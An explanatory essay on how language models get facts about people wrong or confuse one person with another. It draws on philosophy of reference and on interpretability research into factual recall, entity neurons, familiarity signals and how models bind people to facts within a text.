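# Wrong facts and wrong identities: how language models misrepresent people

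## The difference between a wrong fact about a person and a wrong person

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants run on such models, and people use them to look up job applicants, politicians, or themselves. Some of the answers are false, often only in a detail, such as a wrong birthplace in an otherwise correct biography. Sometimes the error is more serious, and the model answers as though the name belonged to somebody else, to nobody, or to a person of quite different character. Philosophers were debating a closely related question, what makes a name refer to one person and not another, decades before language models existed.

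An invented volcanologist, Marit Castellow, shares a name with an invented accountant convicted of fraud. Two models answer ten questions about the volcanologist.

| Question | True answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Whitby | Scarborough | Bradford |
| Year of birth | 1971 | 1971 | 1964 |
| Degree | geology | geology | accountancy |
| Occupation | volcanologist | volcanologist | accountant |
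| Home | Catania | Catania | Leeds |
| Criminal record | none | none | fraud, 2009 |
| Book | a history of Etna | a history of Etna | a history of Etna |
| Award | a medal for fieldwork | a medal for fieldwork | a medal for fieldwork |
| Spouse | a violinist | a violinist | a violinist |
| Hobby | fell running | fell running | fell running |

Model A gets one fact wrong, while Model B gets six wrong, all of which would be correct if the question were about the accountant.

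The pattern of errors matters more than their number. A model that made six unrelated mistakes about an obscure scientist would just be badly informed about her, but Model B's six wrong answers all match the accountant's details. If each question had twenty plausible wrong answers, all equally likely, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of this would be one in 20⁶, or one in 64 million. A mix-up of the two women explains the answers far better.

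Model A makes an *attribute error*, attaching one false fact to the right person. Model B makes an *identity error*, in which the model represents the wrong person or its representation of the person as a whole is faulty, so many answers go wrong together. Both are working terms, not established ones. The nearest published distinction comes from research on making models forget. In *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing a whole identity from removing chosen facts. They generated 1,000 fictional film actors and directors with exactly twenty facts each. Invented people are useful for this work because they cannot have appeared in any model's original training data. With a real person, researchers often cannot tell whether a model has forgotten a fact or never learned it.

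Identity errors take at least three forms. Model B's error is *conflation*, in which a model treats facts about two or more people as facts about one. In *loss of recognition*, a model no longer connects a person's name with what it learned about them. It might reply that it has no information on any Marit Castellow, or make up a generic scientist to fit the name. (A model whose training text never mentioned her is merely ignorant.) The third form is a *shift in overall reputation*, which the table would not detect. A model could get all ten answers right and still advise a charity against appointing Castellow as treasurer, call the evidence in her book doubtful, and describe her medal as controversial, even though nothing in her life justifies any of this.

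The two kinds of error differ in degree. A model might answer nine questions about a woman correctly but wrongly add a fraud conviction. That is a single false fact, but it will probably affect what the model writes about her career, her honesty and her suitability for a job. A wrong birthplace can also lead to errors about her nationality or first language. An error is closer to a wrong identity the more other answers it affects, and the more those answers point to a common source.

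### Wrong about almost everything, and still about her

Descriptivism is the philosophical view that a name stands for whoever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. On this view, enough wrong facts can add up to a wrong person. Ted Sider's handout *Kripke against Descriptivism* quotes a passage in which Bertrand Russell treats "Homer" as short for a description such as "the author of the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*". Later versions replaced the single description with a cluster of all the properties the speaker believes the bearer of the name to have, with the important ones weighted more heavily. If exactly one individual has most of these properties, after weighting, the name refers to that individual. Otherwise, it refers to nobody.

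If the vote is applied to Model B's answers, treating them as beliefs of equal weight, the accountant wins by six to four. The peculiar result is that "Marit Castellow has a conviction for fraud" would be a true sentence about the accountant, and the volcanologist would have no grounds for complaint.

The standard case against descriptivism comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks his audience to imagine that a man called Schmidt did the work and died, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions people associate with it, then everybody who knew only that one "fact" has been talking about Schmidt when they said "Gödel". But they have been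 talking about Gödel and saying something false about him, so those descriptions do not fix whom the name refers to.

The argument depends on the judgment in the middle, which Kripke defends mostly with real examples. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers, which, Kripke had heard, Dedekind found first. Kripke also often used to hear that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. People who believe these things are mistaken about Peano and Einstein, which they could not be if each name referred to whoever fit the belief. Kripke also claims that a name can still refer to someone even when everything the speaker believes about that person is true of no one.

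A descriptivist can retreat to a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness proof". Kripke replies that this is circular. People can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so the attribution cannot explain how they refer to him.

In Kripke's own picture, a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads. Someone far down the chain may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" and be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. That person still refers to Feynman when using his name, because the chain leads back to him.

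Model B is harder than the Gödel case. Gödel's deceived admirers have one chain with a false belief at the end of it, while Model B has two chains because its text is about two women with the same name. Gareth Evans's amendment to Kripke helps here. According to the University of Washington lecture notes *Evans*, a name refers to the object that is the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. Evans imagines a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old people call him Turnip because they think he is the youth returned. The young pick up the name, and the old die off. If the old people passed on little about the original Turnip, the name now refers to the hermit. If they passed on many stories about the original Turnip, the name may still refer to him, and the young are mistaken about who the hermit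 is.

Nothing in the story marks exactly when the name's reference changes, which is one reason to expect no sharp line between a model that is badly wrong about the volcanologist and one that is describing the accountant. Philosophers also dispute whether a model's words refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the histories of the words in the training text may be enough for them to refer, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions that meaning requires. The distinction between the two kinds of error holds whichever side is right, because anyone can check whose life the model's answers match.

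### Files and labels

Philosophers explain this difference using the idea of a *mental file*. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, give the usual definition of a file as a cluster of predicates that a thinker stores and uses together, presuming that they are all true of one thing. The file has a label, such as a name, and it has contents. Recanati (2013), in *Empty Singular Terms in the Mental-File Framework*, distinguishes the file from its contents. What a file is about depends on where its information comes from, even when that information is wrong. A file on Gödel can therefore be full of false information and still be about him, and it can remain the same file as its owner corrects the entries.

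In these terms, an attribute error is a false entry in the right file, and loss of recognition is a label that opens no file. Recanati's account of merging helps explain conflation. Someone who learns that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman first links the two files, so that information can flow between them. Later the person may open an inclusive file, transfer all the consistent information into it and delete the originals. This is sound when both files are about the same person. Conflation also results in a single file, but the information in it is about two different people.

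A merged file also produces falsehoods that neither original file contained. Goodman and Genone explain that if "is F" and "is G" are in one file, the thinker may conclude that something is both F and G without any further premise. Model B's answers imply that an accountant with a fraud conviction won a medal for fieldwork on volcanoes, which is true of neither woman.

The file image fits a shift in reputation less well, because a bad reputation seems more like a remark on the cover that affects how a reader takes every page inside than like one more entry. Goodman and Genone also leave open whether files are real structures in the mind or only a handy model for predicting behaviour. The same caution applies to language models. Saying that a model has a "file" on Castellow need not mean that the network contains a separate structure for her.

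### Where a model keeps and moves its facts

In the design called the *transformer*, a model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Marit Castellow" might become four tokens. The model turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, often dozens.

At each token position runs a vector that every layer reads and adds to, the *residual stream*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its value at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that the components have written to it so far. For a single standard layer, this comes to:

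new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*Attention* carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) is the part of each transformer layer that works on one token position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Attention brings the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers also think that MLP layers store many facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) sketches how a single MLP layer could both combine the parts of a name and retrieve associated facts at the token "Jordan".

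Information flows only forwards, so the model cannot use "Castellow" when it processes "Marit". The whole name is first available at its last token. The activity a model produces when it processes a mention of a person is its *entity representation* of that person. An *entity* is any particular person, organisation, place or thing that text can be about.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well language models' internal representations keep entities apart. They took the vector at the last token of each mention and checked whether mentions of the same entity clustered together, apart from mentions of other entities. On a scale where 1 means clean separation, five models from GPT-2 to Llama-3 scored about 0.8 to 0.9 when one name could belong to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one entity went by several names. In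 one Llama-2 model, the country Georgia and the American state Georgia started out mixed together but were clearly separate by layer 8. The models are small by 2026 standards, and the scores measure how vectors cluster, not whether the models' answers are true. Still, the scores suggest that the separation between entities inside a model is a matter of degree.

Researchers commonly write individual facts as *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as (Marit Castellow, place of birth, Whitby). Model A has the right subject and relation but the wrong object. Model B's six false triples would all be correct if their subject were the accountant, but the notation doesn't show this because the two women have the same name. A model has only the name and the surrounding text to identify which woman is meant, whereas a database can give each her own identification number.

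It also matters whether a fact is in the model's weights or its prompt. The *weights* are numbers, set in training, that determine what each layer computes, and they stay fixed until somebody changes them. The *prompt* is the text the model is given when it answers, including the user's question and any accompanying documents. Many assistants also search the web and add the pages they retrieve to the prompt. Model B's answers could therefore come from weights that mix up the two women, or from sound weights and a retrieved newspaper report of the accountant's trial. Asking again with search switched off is a quick but imperfect check. The difference has practical consequences for anyone who wants the answers corrected, or who goes to court over them as several people have, because taking down the newspaper report and changing the weights each address only one of these sources.

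## How a model gets from a name to a person

Without web search, a model completing "Marit Castellow lives in" must use the few tokens of her name to retrieve facts about her from its weights. An error early in this process could make everything the model writes about her wrong, while one near the end might affect only one fact.

### From name to answer in three steps

Much of the later work builds on Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

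In their account, the model builds a description of the subject at the last token of the subject's name. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Attention at that position then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

To see what the subject's vector contained, the researchers converted it into a ranking of vocabulary words and took the top 50. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The share of the 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. For the average of the name's starting vectors, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the associations must come from later processing. In GPT-2, cancelling the output of ten consecutive early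 MLP layers at the subject vector's position cut the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling the output of attention.

To study the other two steps, they stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, but at earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject. In the final step, attention does more than copy the subject's vector. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector, among all the words in the vocabulary, and attention moved it to the top.

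This order of events affects how far each kind of error spreads. In "Marit Castellow lives in", the name comes first, and information flows only forwards, so the model computes the same vector at "Castellow" whether the next words are "lives in", "studied" or "won a medal for". If that vector carries the accountant's associations, the model draws on them for every later question. If the vector is sound but attention picks out the wrong town, the error affects only that answer. The argument is weaker for a question such as "Where does Marit Castellow live?", because the model has already processed "where" when it reaches her name.

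The outline has held up, with refinements. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the canonical picture, but adds that several mechanisms contribute to an answer at once and their effects add up. One mechanism involves the many *heads* in an attention layer, each of which moves information in its own way. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) identified *relation heads*, which attend to the relation and largely ignore the subject. For a question about a birthplace, such a head would raise the scores of places in general, whoever the question was about. When the researchers replaced the output of the main relation heads with output from a prompt about a different subject, accuracy did not fall on average. Relation heads matter for invented facts because they explain why wrong answers of the right type often rank near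 the top. Preliminary results suggested that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

The timing also seems fairly general. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that in four model architectures, the relation starts to control the output in the middle layers, and the particular entity only in the late ones. The prompts concerned countries, verbs and chemical elements, among other things, so applying the result to people is an extrapolation. The location of recall varies more. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), models in the Qwen family rely heavily on early attention layers. When a subject is only one token long, some of the recall shifts to the word after it.

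### A neuron for Barack Obama

Geva and colleagues found that associations come from many early MLP layers. That leaves open whether a model has a single place where it connects a name to a particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such a place in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The title alludes to the *grandmother cell*, an old hypothesis in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond to one person, such as one's grandmother.

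An MLP layer consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron detects some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. An *entity neuron* would respond to mentions of one entity and add a vector that helps the rest of the network treat the mention as that entity.

The researchers searched the roughly half a million neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. They chose 200 popular entities: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. For each one they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so the researchers put the activations on a common scale:

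z = (activation − usual activation) / usual spread

They estimated the usual activation and spread from 399 prompts that had nothing to do with the entity. They then gave each neuron a *stability score*:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. A neuron with z-values of 8 and 10 on two prompts has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 18 has a slightly higher mean, 10, but its standard deviation is 8 and it scores only 12.5. (The actual formulas also add a tiny constant to each denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.)

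The search covered all 28 layers, but for 99% of the entities, the top-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5.

A neuron can respond reliably to a name without influencing the model's answers, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons. In the suppression test, they multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. Suppressing Barack Obama's neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2, reduced recall of facts about him to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is the model's performance with an unfamiliar name. Recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression substantially impaired recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model in general. This happened less often for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82).

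A factor of −3 reverses the neuron's usual output vector and triples its strength, rather than just silencing the neuron. The test therefore shows that this neuron can block access to facts about Obama, but not that the model needs the neuron in ordinary use.

In the reverse test, injection, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. Then they activated one entity's neuron. The model could answer 109 questions with the real name, and activating the right neuron restored 63.3% of those answers. The average vector alone restored 1.8%, as did activating a different entity's neuron. Of 79 entities, 41 passed this test with a single neuron and 42 with several, so using more neurons made almost no difference.

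Most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. "FBI" shared a neuron with the agency's full name, and "Paris" had the same neuron in several scripts. The version of the model trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities. A neuron that responds to a name across spellings and languages seems to identify the entity rather than detect a particular string of letters.

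The 63.3% figure comes from a lenient test, though. For each entity, the researchers tried nine injection strengths, from 1 to 200, and kept the best result. They also counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The localisation used only two prompts per entity, which makes individual results unstable. All 200 entities are popular, so the study provides little evidence about somebody like Castellow.

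Results in other model families were much weaker. The table below starts from the same 200 entities each time. An entity passed the injection test here if its answers regained at least 30% of their normal probability and clearly beat both controls.

| Model | Passed suppression test | Of these, passed injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
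| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the method identified exactly the same neuron only 30–50% of the time when a name was spelled differently, shortened to an acronym or written in another language. Even within the family, the causal results were weaker for Qwen3-8B than for the earlier Qwen2.5. Entity neurons may be common in language models but hard for this method to detect outside the Qwen family, or they may be mostly peculiar to that family.

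Another reason for caution is that some neurons in the full list for Qwen2.5-7B seem to follow the final word of a name at least as much as the entity. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the method reads activations at the last token of the name. Other neurons that passed the suppression test belong to "Paul", "Peter" and "David", which are rarely enough to identify a person on their own.

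The two Marit Castellows share every token of their name, so a neuron that responds to the name in the first few layers will probably respond to both of them, and the model may have to rely largely on later layers to tell them apart. A model can therefore respond reliably to a name under every spelling and still confuse the people who share it.

### Facts spread over many layers

A single neuron might give a model access to facts about Obama without containing those facts. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have to process a name before the model can answer a question about that person.

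One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". They first found the earliest layer after which Merkel's vector needed no further processing, which was layer 9 in this example. They then tried skipping layers below it, replacing the activity at Merkel's name in each skipped layer with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. Feeding the starting vector for Merkel's name straight into layer 4 worked, and so did a further jump to layer 8. Jumping straight to layer 5 instead made the model answer "English".

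For most facts, several layers, often not adjacent, had to process the name. No single layer or block of neighbouring layers held the fact. Most facts also had at least one backup route, usually deeper and longer than the model's normal route.

These findings may be compatible with entity neurons. Yona and colleagues describe their neurons as access points to facts that the network stores elsewhere in distributed form. If the model's knowledge of a person is like a mental file, the file's label could be compact while its contents are spread through the network. Damage to the label would then look like forgetting the person, although the facts were still in the weights. This is an attractive explanation of loss of recognition, but nobody has yet tested for both the compact label and the distributed contents in one model. Hochman and colleagues used two models in which the evidence for entity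 neurons is comparatively weak.

It is uncertain whether models form this compact label, at least for less famous people. Much of this research reads a person's representation at the last token of the name, assuming that the model has gathered the whole name there. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They gave the model only the vector from a name's last token and a trained instruction vector, and had it write out the full name. The best models succeeded for about 65% of names. One of them, Phi-2, reached 93% when it could also see the original sentence.

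The last token often does not hold the entire name. The model can recover the rest from the earlier tokens, as long as they are still in its context. Frequency in the training text mattered more than length. A common name behaves almost like a single vocabulary item, while a rare one remains a string of parts. Names still differ from arbitrary three-token sequences, for which the success rate was only 9% when the researchers tried the same thing.

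Failing to spell a name is different from failing to identify its bearer, and the scoring was strict, counting "New York City" for "NYC" as a failure. Another result separates spelling from knowledge more directly. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name helped the model reproduce the name more often, but made related facts, such as a landmark's country, harder to extract. The last token's vector may omit some of the spelling and still be the best single place to look for facts. For someone with a rare name, however, it would be unwise to assume that one vector represents the whole person.

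### Do different mentions lead to the same person?

A model needs to treat "Obama", "Barack Obama" and "the former president" as mentions of one man, and two women called Marit Castellow as two people. Clustering scores from Sakata and colleagues indicate that models do both imperfectly. In Llama-2 7B, the separation was best around layers 6 to 8 of 32 and got worse afterwards. One explanation they offer is that later layers are used increasingly to predict the next word.

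The spread of an entity's mentions seems to affect a model's answers. Sakata and colleagues took 20 organisations whose names vary little and 20 whose names vary a lot, and asked Llama-2 7B when each was founded and where it was headquartered, using every available name. The most frequent answer accounted for an average of 71% of responses for organisations with similar names and 39% for those with very different names. The same model's clustering score dropped to 0.5 for cases such as Saski Baskonia, a Spanish basketball club that has also gone by the name Taugrés.

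A person who has changed her name, or who publishes under one name and appears in court records under another, could have the same problem. The model might have learned a lot about her but connect only some of it with the name in the question. The experiment does not quite establish this, because an unusual former name may also be rare in the training text, and rarity alone would make the answers less consistent.

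In a more direct test, researchers inserted one entity's vector into a question that asked the model to choose between two entities, such as San Diego and San Francisco. With vectors from early layers, the model answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was somewhat higher for entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18. How neatly a model's vectors cluster is therefore a weak guide to whether it will confuse a particular pair.

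The clustering scores probably also overstate how well the models tell entities apart. Because a model cannot look ahead, the researchers entered each sentence twice and measured the second copy, after the model had already processed the whole sentence. An ordinary question about Castellow appears only once. The method also misses any confusion with an entity outside the test data, so if the accountant is absent, it won't detect even a complete merger of the two women.

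### Familiar names and invented facts

A chat model asked about a name must also either answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that influence which it does. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

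They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that approximates a model's internal vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some directions were active almost only at the last token of known names, and others almost only at the last token of unknown names. The same directions separated known from unknown names for all four types of entity. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity direction, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity one.

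When researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also responded that it did not know about a famous basketball player. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, the model refused much less often. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The unmodified model had declined to answer.

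The signals also affect recall. The attention heads that read out attributes normally attend more strongly to the name of a known entity. Turning up the unknown-entity direction weakened this attention even for famous names, so a false signal of unfamiliarity could prevent a model from recalling facts it has learned. The interventions were strong, at about twice the usual length of the residual vector, and their effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Amplification at this strength shows that the signal can drive the behaviour, but it is less clear how much it does so in everyday use.

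In this research, "known" means little more than "familiar". Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared familiarity with accuracy in four Polish models of different sizes. The test set contained famous, obscure and invented athletes, 42 of each, as well as cities, writers and musicians. A simple classifier used the models' internal activity to tell famous names from invented ones. It scored at least 0.99 at every model size, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Famous and obscure real names were almost as easy to tell apart, so the signal doesn't just reflect how odd the invented names look.

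The models were much worse at giving correct facts about athletes than at recognising them. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and counted the athletes for whom all five were right. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19 out of 42. A more lenient marking scheme, which forgave omissions and cut-off sentences, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models typically got the identity right but added false achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A signal that separated right answers from wrong ones was also much harder to find than a signal for familiarity.

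The models rarely used the information they had. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who did not exist, they declined twice and hedged once. Larger and newer models get more facts right, but false recognition persists. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were right more than 97% of the time about the gender and age of public figures they recognised, but they also claimed to recognise a specific individual behind 14–20% of made-up names.

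Together, these mechanisms explain why a model is especially likely to make up facts about a person whose name is only partly familiar. Suppose the training text mentions Castellow the volcanologist in a few dozen conference reports, none of which gives her birthplace. Her name is familiar, so the model's tendency to decline is weak. The vector at "Castellow" carries associations with geology and the north of England, while relation heads raise the scores of towns in general, so a plausible northern town gets the highest score. This would produce errors like Model A's "Scarborough", a seaside town not far from the true answer, Whitby. A model trained to admit ignorance might have declined the same question about a complete stranger, and it would probably have learned a celebrity's birthplace.

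This account combines results from different models, and the experiments cover the half-known case least. Ferrando and colleagues left out every entity that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. Still, Brzezinka's results for famous athletes show the pattern, since the models recognised the athletes' names almost perfectly but got many of their achievements wrong.

When two people share a name, a model may treat the name as familiar because of text about the wrong person. If nearly all the training text about "Marit Castellow" concerns the accountant's trial, the model may still answer a question about the volcanologist with confidence. Its guess about her birthplace would then lean towards Bradford, and it would fill other gaps in her biography with details suited to an accountant. Including a reliable biography of the volcanologist in the prompt can remove much of the need to guess.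 If the prompt describes both women, though, the model also has to keep track of which facts belong to whom.

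## How a model keeps two people apart within one text

Suppose a model is told in a prompt that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and is then asked which city Bob lives in. The model can get the name of Thailand's capital from its weights, but the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in the prompt, so the model has to pick it up there and retain it until it reaches the question. Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity within one text is called *binding*. A model that fails at it might answer "Paris", which is where Alice lives.

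Binding errors arise while the model processes a particular text, so they don't persist as errors in the weights do. The same model may correctly handle a differently worded text about the same people.

### Tags that pair people with facts

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models keep people apart with abstract tags called *binding IDs*. As the model reads the prompt, it marks "Alice" and "France" as belonging to pair 1, and "Bob" and "Thailand" as belonging to pair 2. The tags don't depend on who the people are. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the tag on "Bob", looks for the attribute with the matching tag, and gets Thailand.

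The tags are vectors, and the model simply adds them to its representation of each word:

vector at "Bob" = Bob + name tag 2

vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + attribute tag 2

This account makes two predictions, which the researchers tested mainly on LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023.

If *factorizability* holds, the activity at each word's position should contain everything the model needs from that word, so researchers can replace it. To test this, they ran the model on a second prompt about other people and countries, then copied the activity at its first country over the activity at "France" in the original prompt. If that country was Italy, the model should now place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The model's answers changed as predicted. When the researchers also replaced the activity at Alice's name, the model linked the new person to the new country and guessed roughly evenly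 when asked about Alice.

If *position independence* holds, the model matches tags and ignores where the words stand. In LLaMA models, researchers can change a word's apparent position without changing the rest of its representation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two names. The answers barely changed, whereas a model that paired each name with the nearest country would have swapped them. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, no matter whom the question was about.

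In the most direct test, the researchers changed only the tags. They estimated the difference between the tags for pair 1 and pair 2 by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both made the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

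Tags can also be more or less distinct. When the researchers gave two pairs tags that were close together, a smaller LLaMA model chose between the pairs almost at random, but its accuracy recovered as they moved the tags apart. A model can therefore partly confuse two people in a text, just as it can partly confuse two people in its weights. Models also don't use tags for everything. In a multiple-choice task, a different model appeared to store each option and its letter together at one position, without a tag to link them.

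### What happens in longer texts

A tag might record little more than whether a pair came first, second or third. This is compatible with position independence, because a model could number the pairs as it reads them and keep the numbers when researchers later move the words.

Recent evidence supports the idea. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts about who eats what. Zhou measured how the internal vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from one person to another. Averaged over many lists, the change amounted to an instruction such as "go from the first fact to the second". Zhou then added these averages to the models' vectors for questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. This moved the answer to the intended fact in 84% of cases for a Qwen model, 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model.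 Adding a random vector almost never had this effect.

The model's count follows the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the model's internal state was closer to the usual pattern for the fact's position than to the pattern for the name's position.

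But order alone doesn't work well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer from a text such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea".

- The *positional mechanism* uses the place of a group in the list. Asked what Tim loves, the model goes to the fourth group and takes the drink from it.
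- The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question. The model looks for whatever the text pairs with "Tim".
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer itself. An earlier step has already picked out "tea", and the pointer leads back to that word.

The reflexive mechanism becomes useful when the question is "Who loves tea?" The vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which comes later in the text, so the model cannot find Tim by searching for a name vector that includes it.

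In ordinary use, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers gave the model a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the vector from the end of this prompt into the end of the original one, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer.

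| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |

With twenty groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the intended one. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had much more influence there. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first.

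Copying the vector could also produce "pie" in this test if the vector already contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check this, the researchers changed the second text's answer to "cod", which was absent from the original. Copying the vector at the same layer did not produce "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer, because the original text had no "cod" to point to. One layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, copying the vector did produce "cod".

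The researchers then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score of *i* = positional curve at *i* + lexical bonus if *i* is the lexical match + reflexive bonus if *i* is the reflexive match

The positional curve is bell-shaped and centred on the intended group. It is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle, so neighbouring groups there also get high scores. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model, where 1 means identical. A version with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. The broader pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the researchers ran all ten of their tasks on only two of the models.

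This suggests that in a document about many people, such as a list of defendants and verdicts, a model is most likely to mix up people mentioned near each other in the middle. Long documents probably make this worse. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened.

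Biographies usually give several facts about each person, so a model must keep track of both the person and the relation each fact describes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for example, Sean hails from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, the vectors for these places formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Pushing a vector along either direction changed the model's answers accordingly. An error along the person direction would produce the answer that Sean lives in Berlin, while an error along the relation direction would produce the answer that he lives in Phoenix. Only the first error mixes up two people, but a reader who saw only the wrong answer might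 not know which error had occurred.

### Errors in reading and errors in answering

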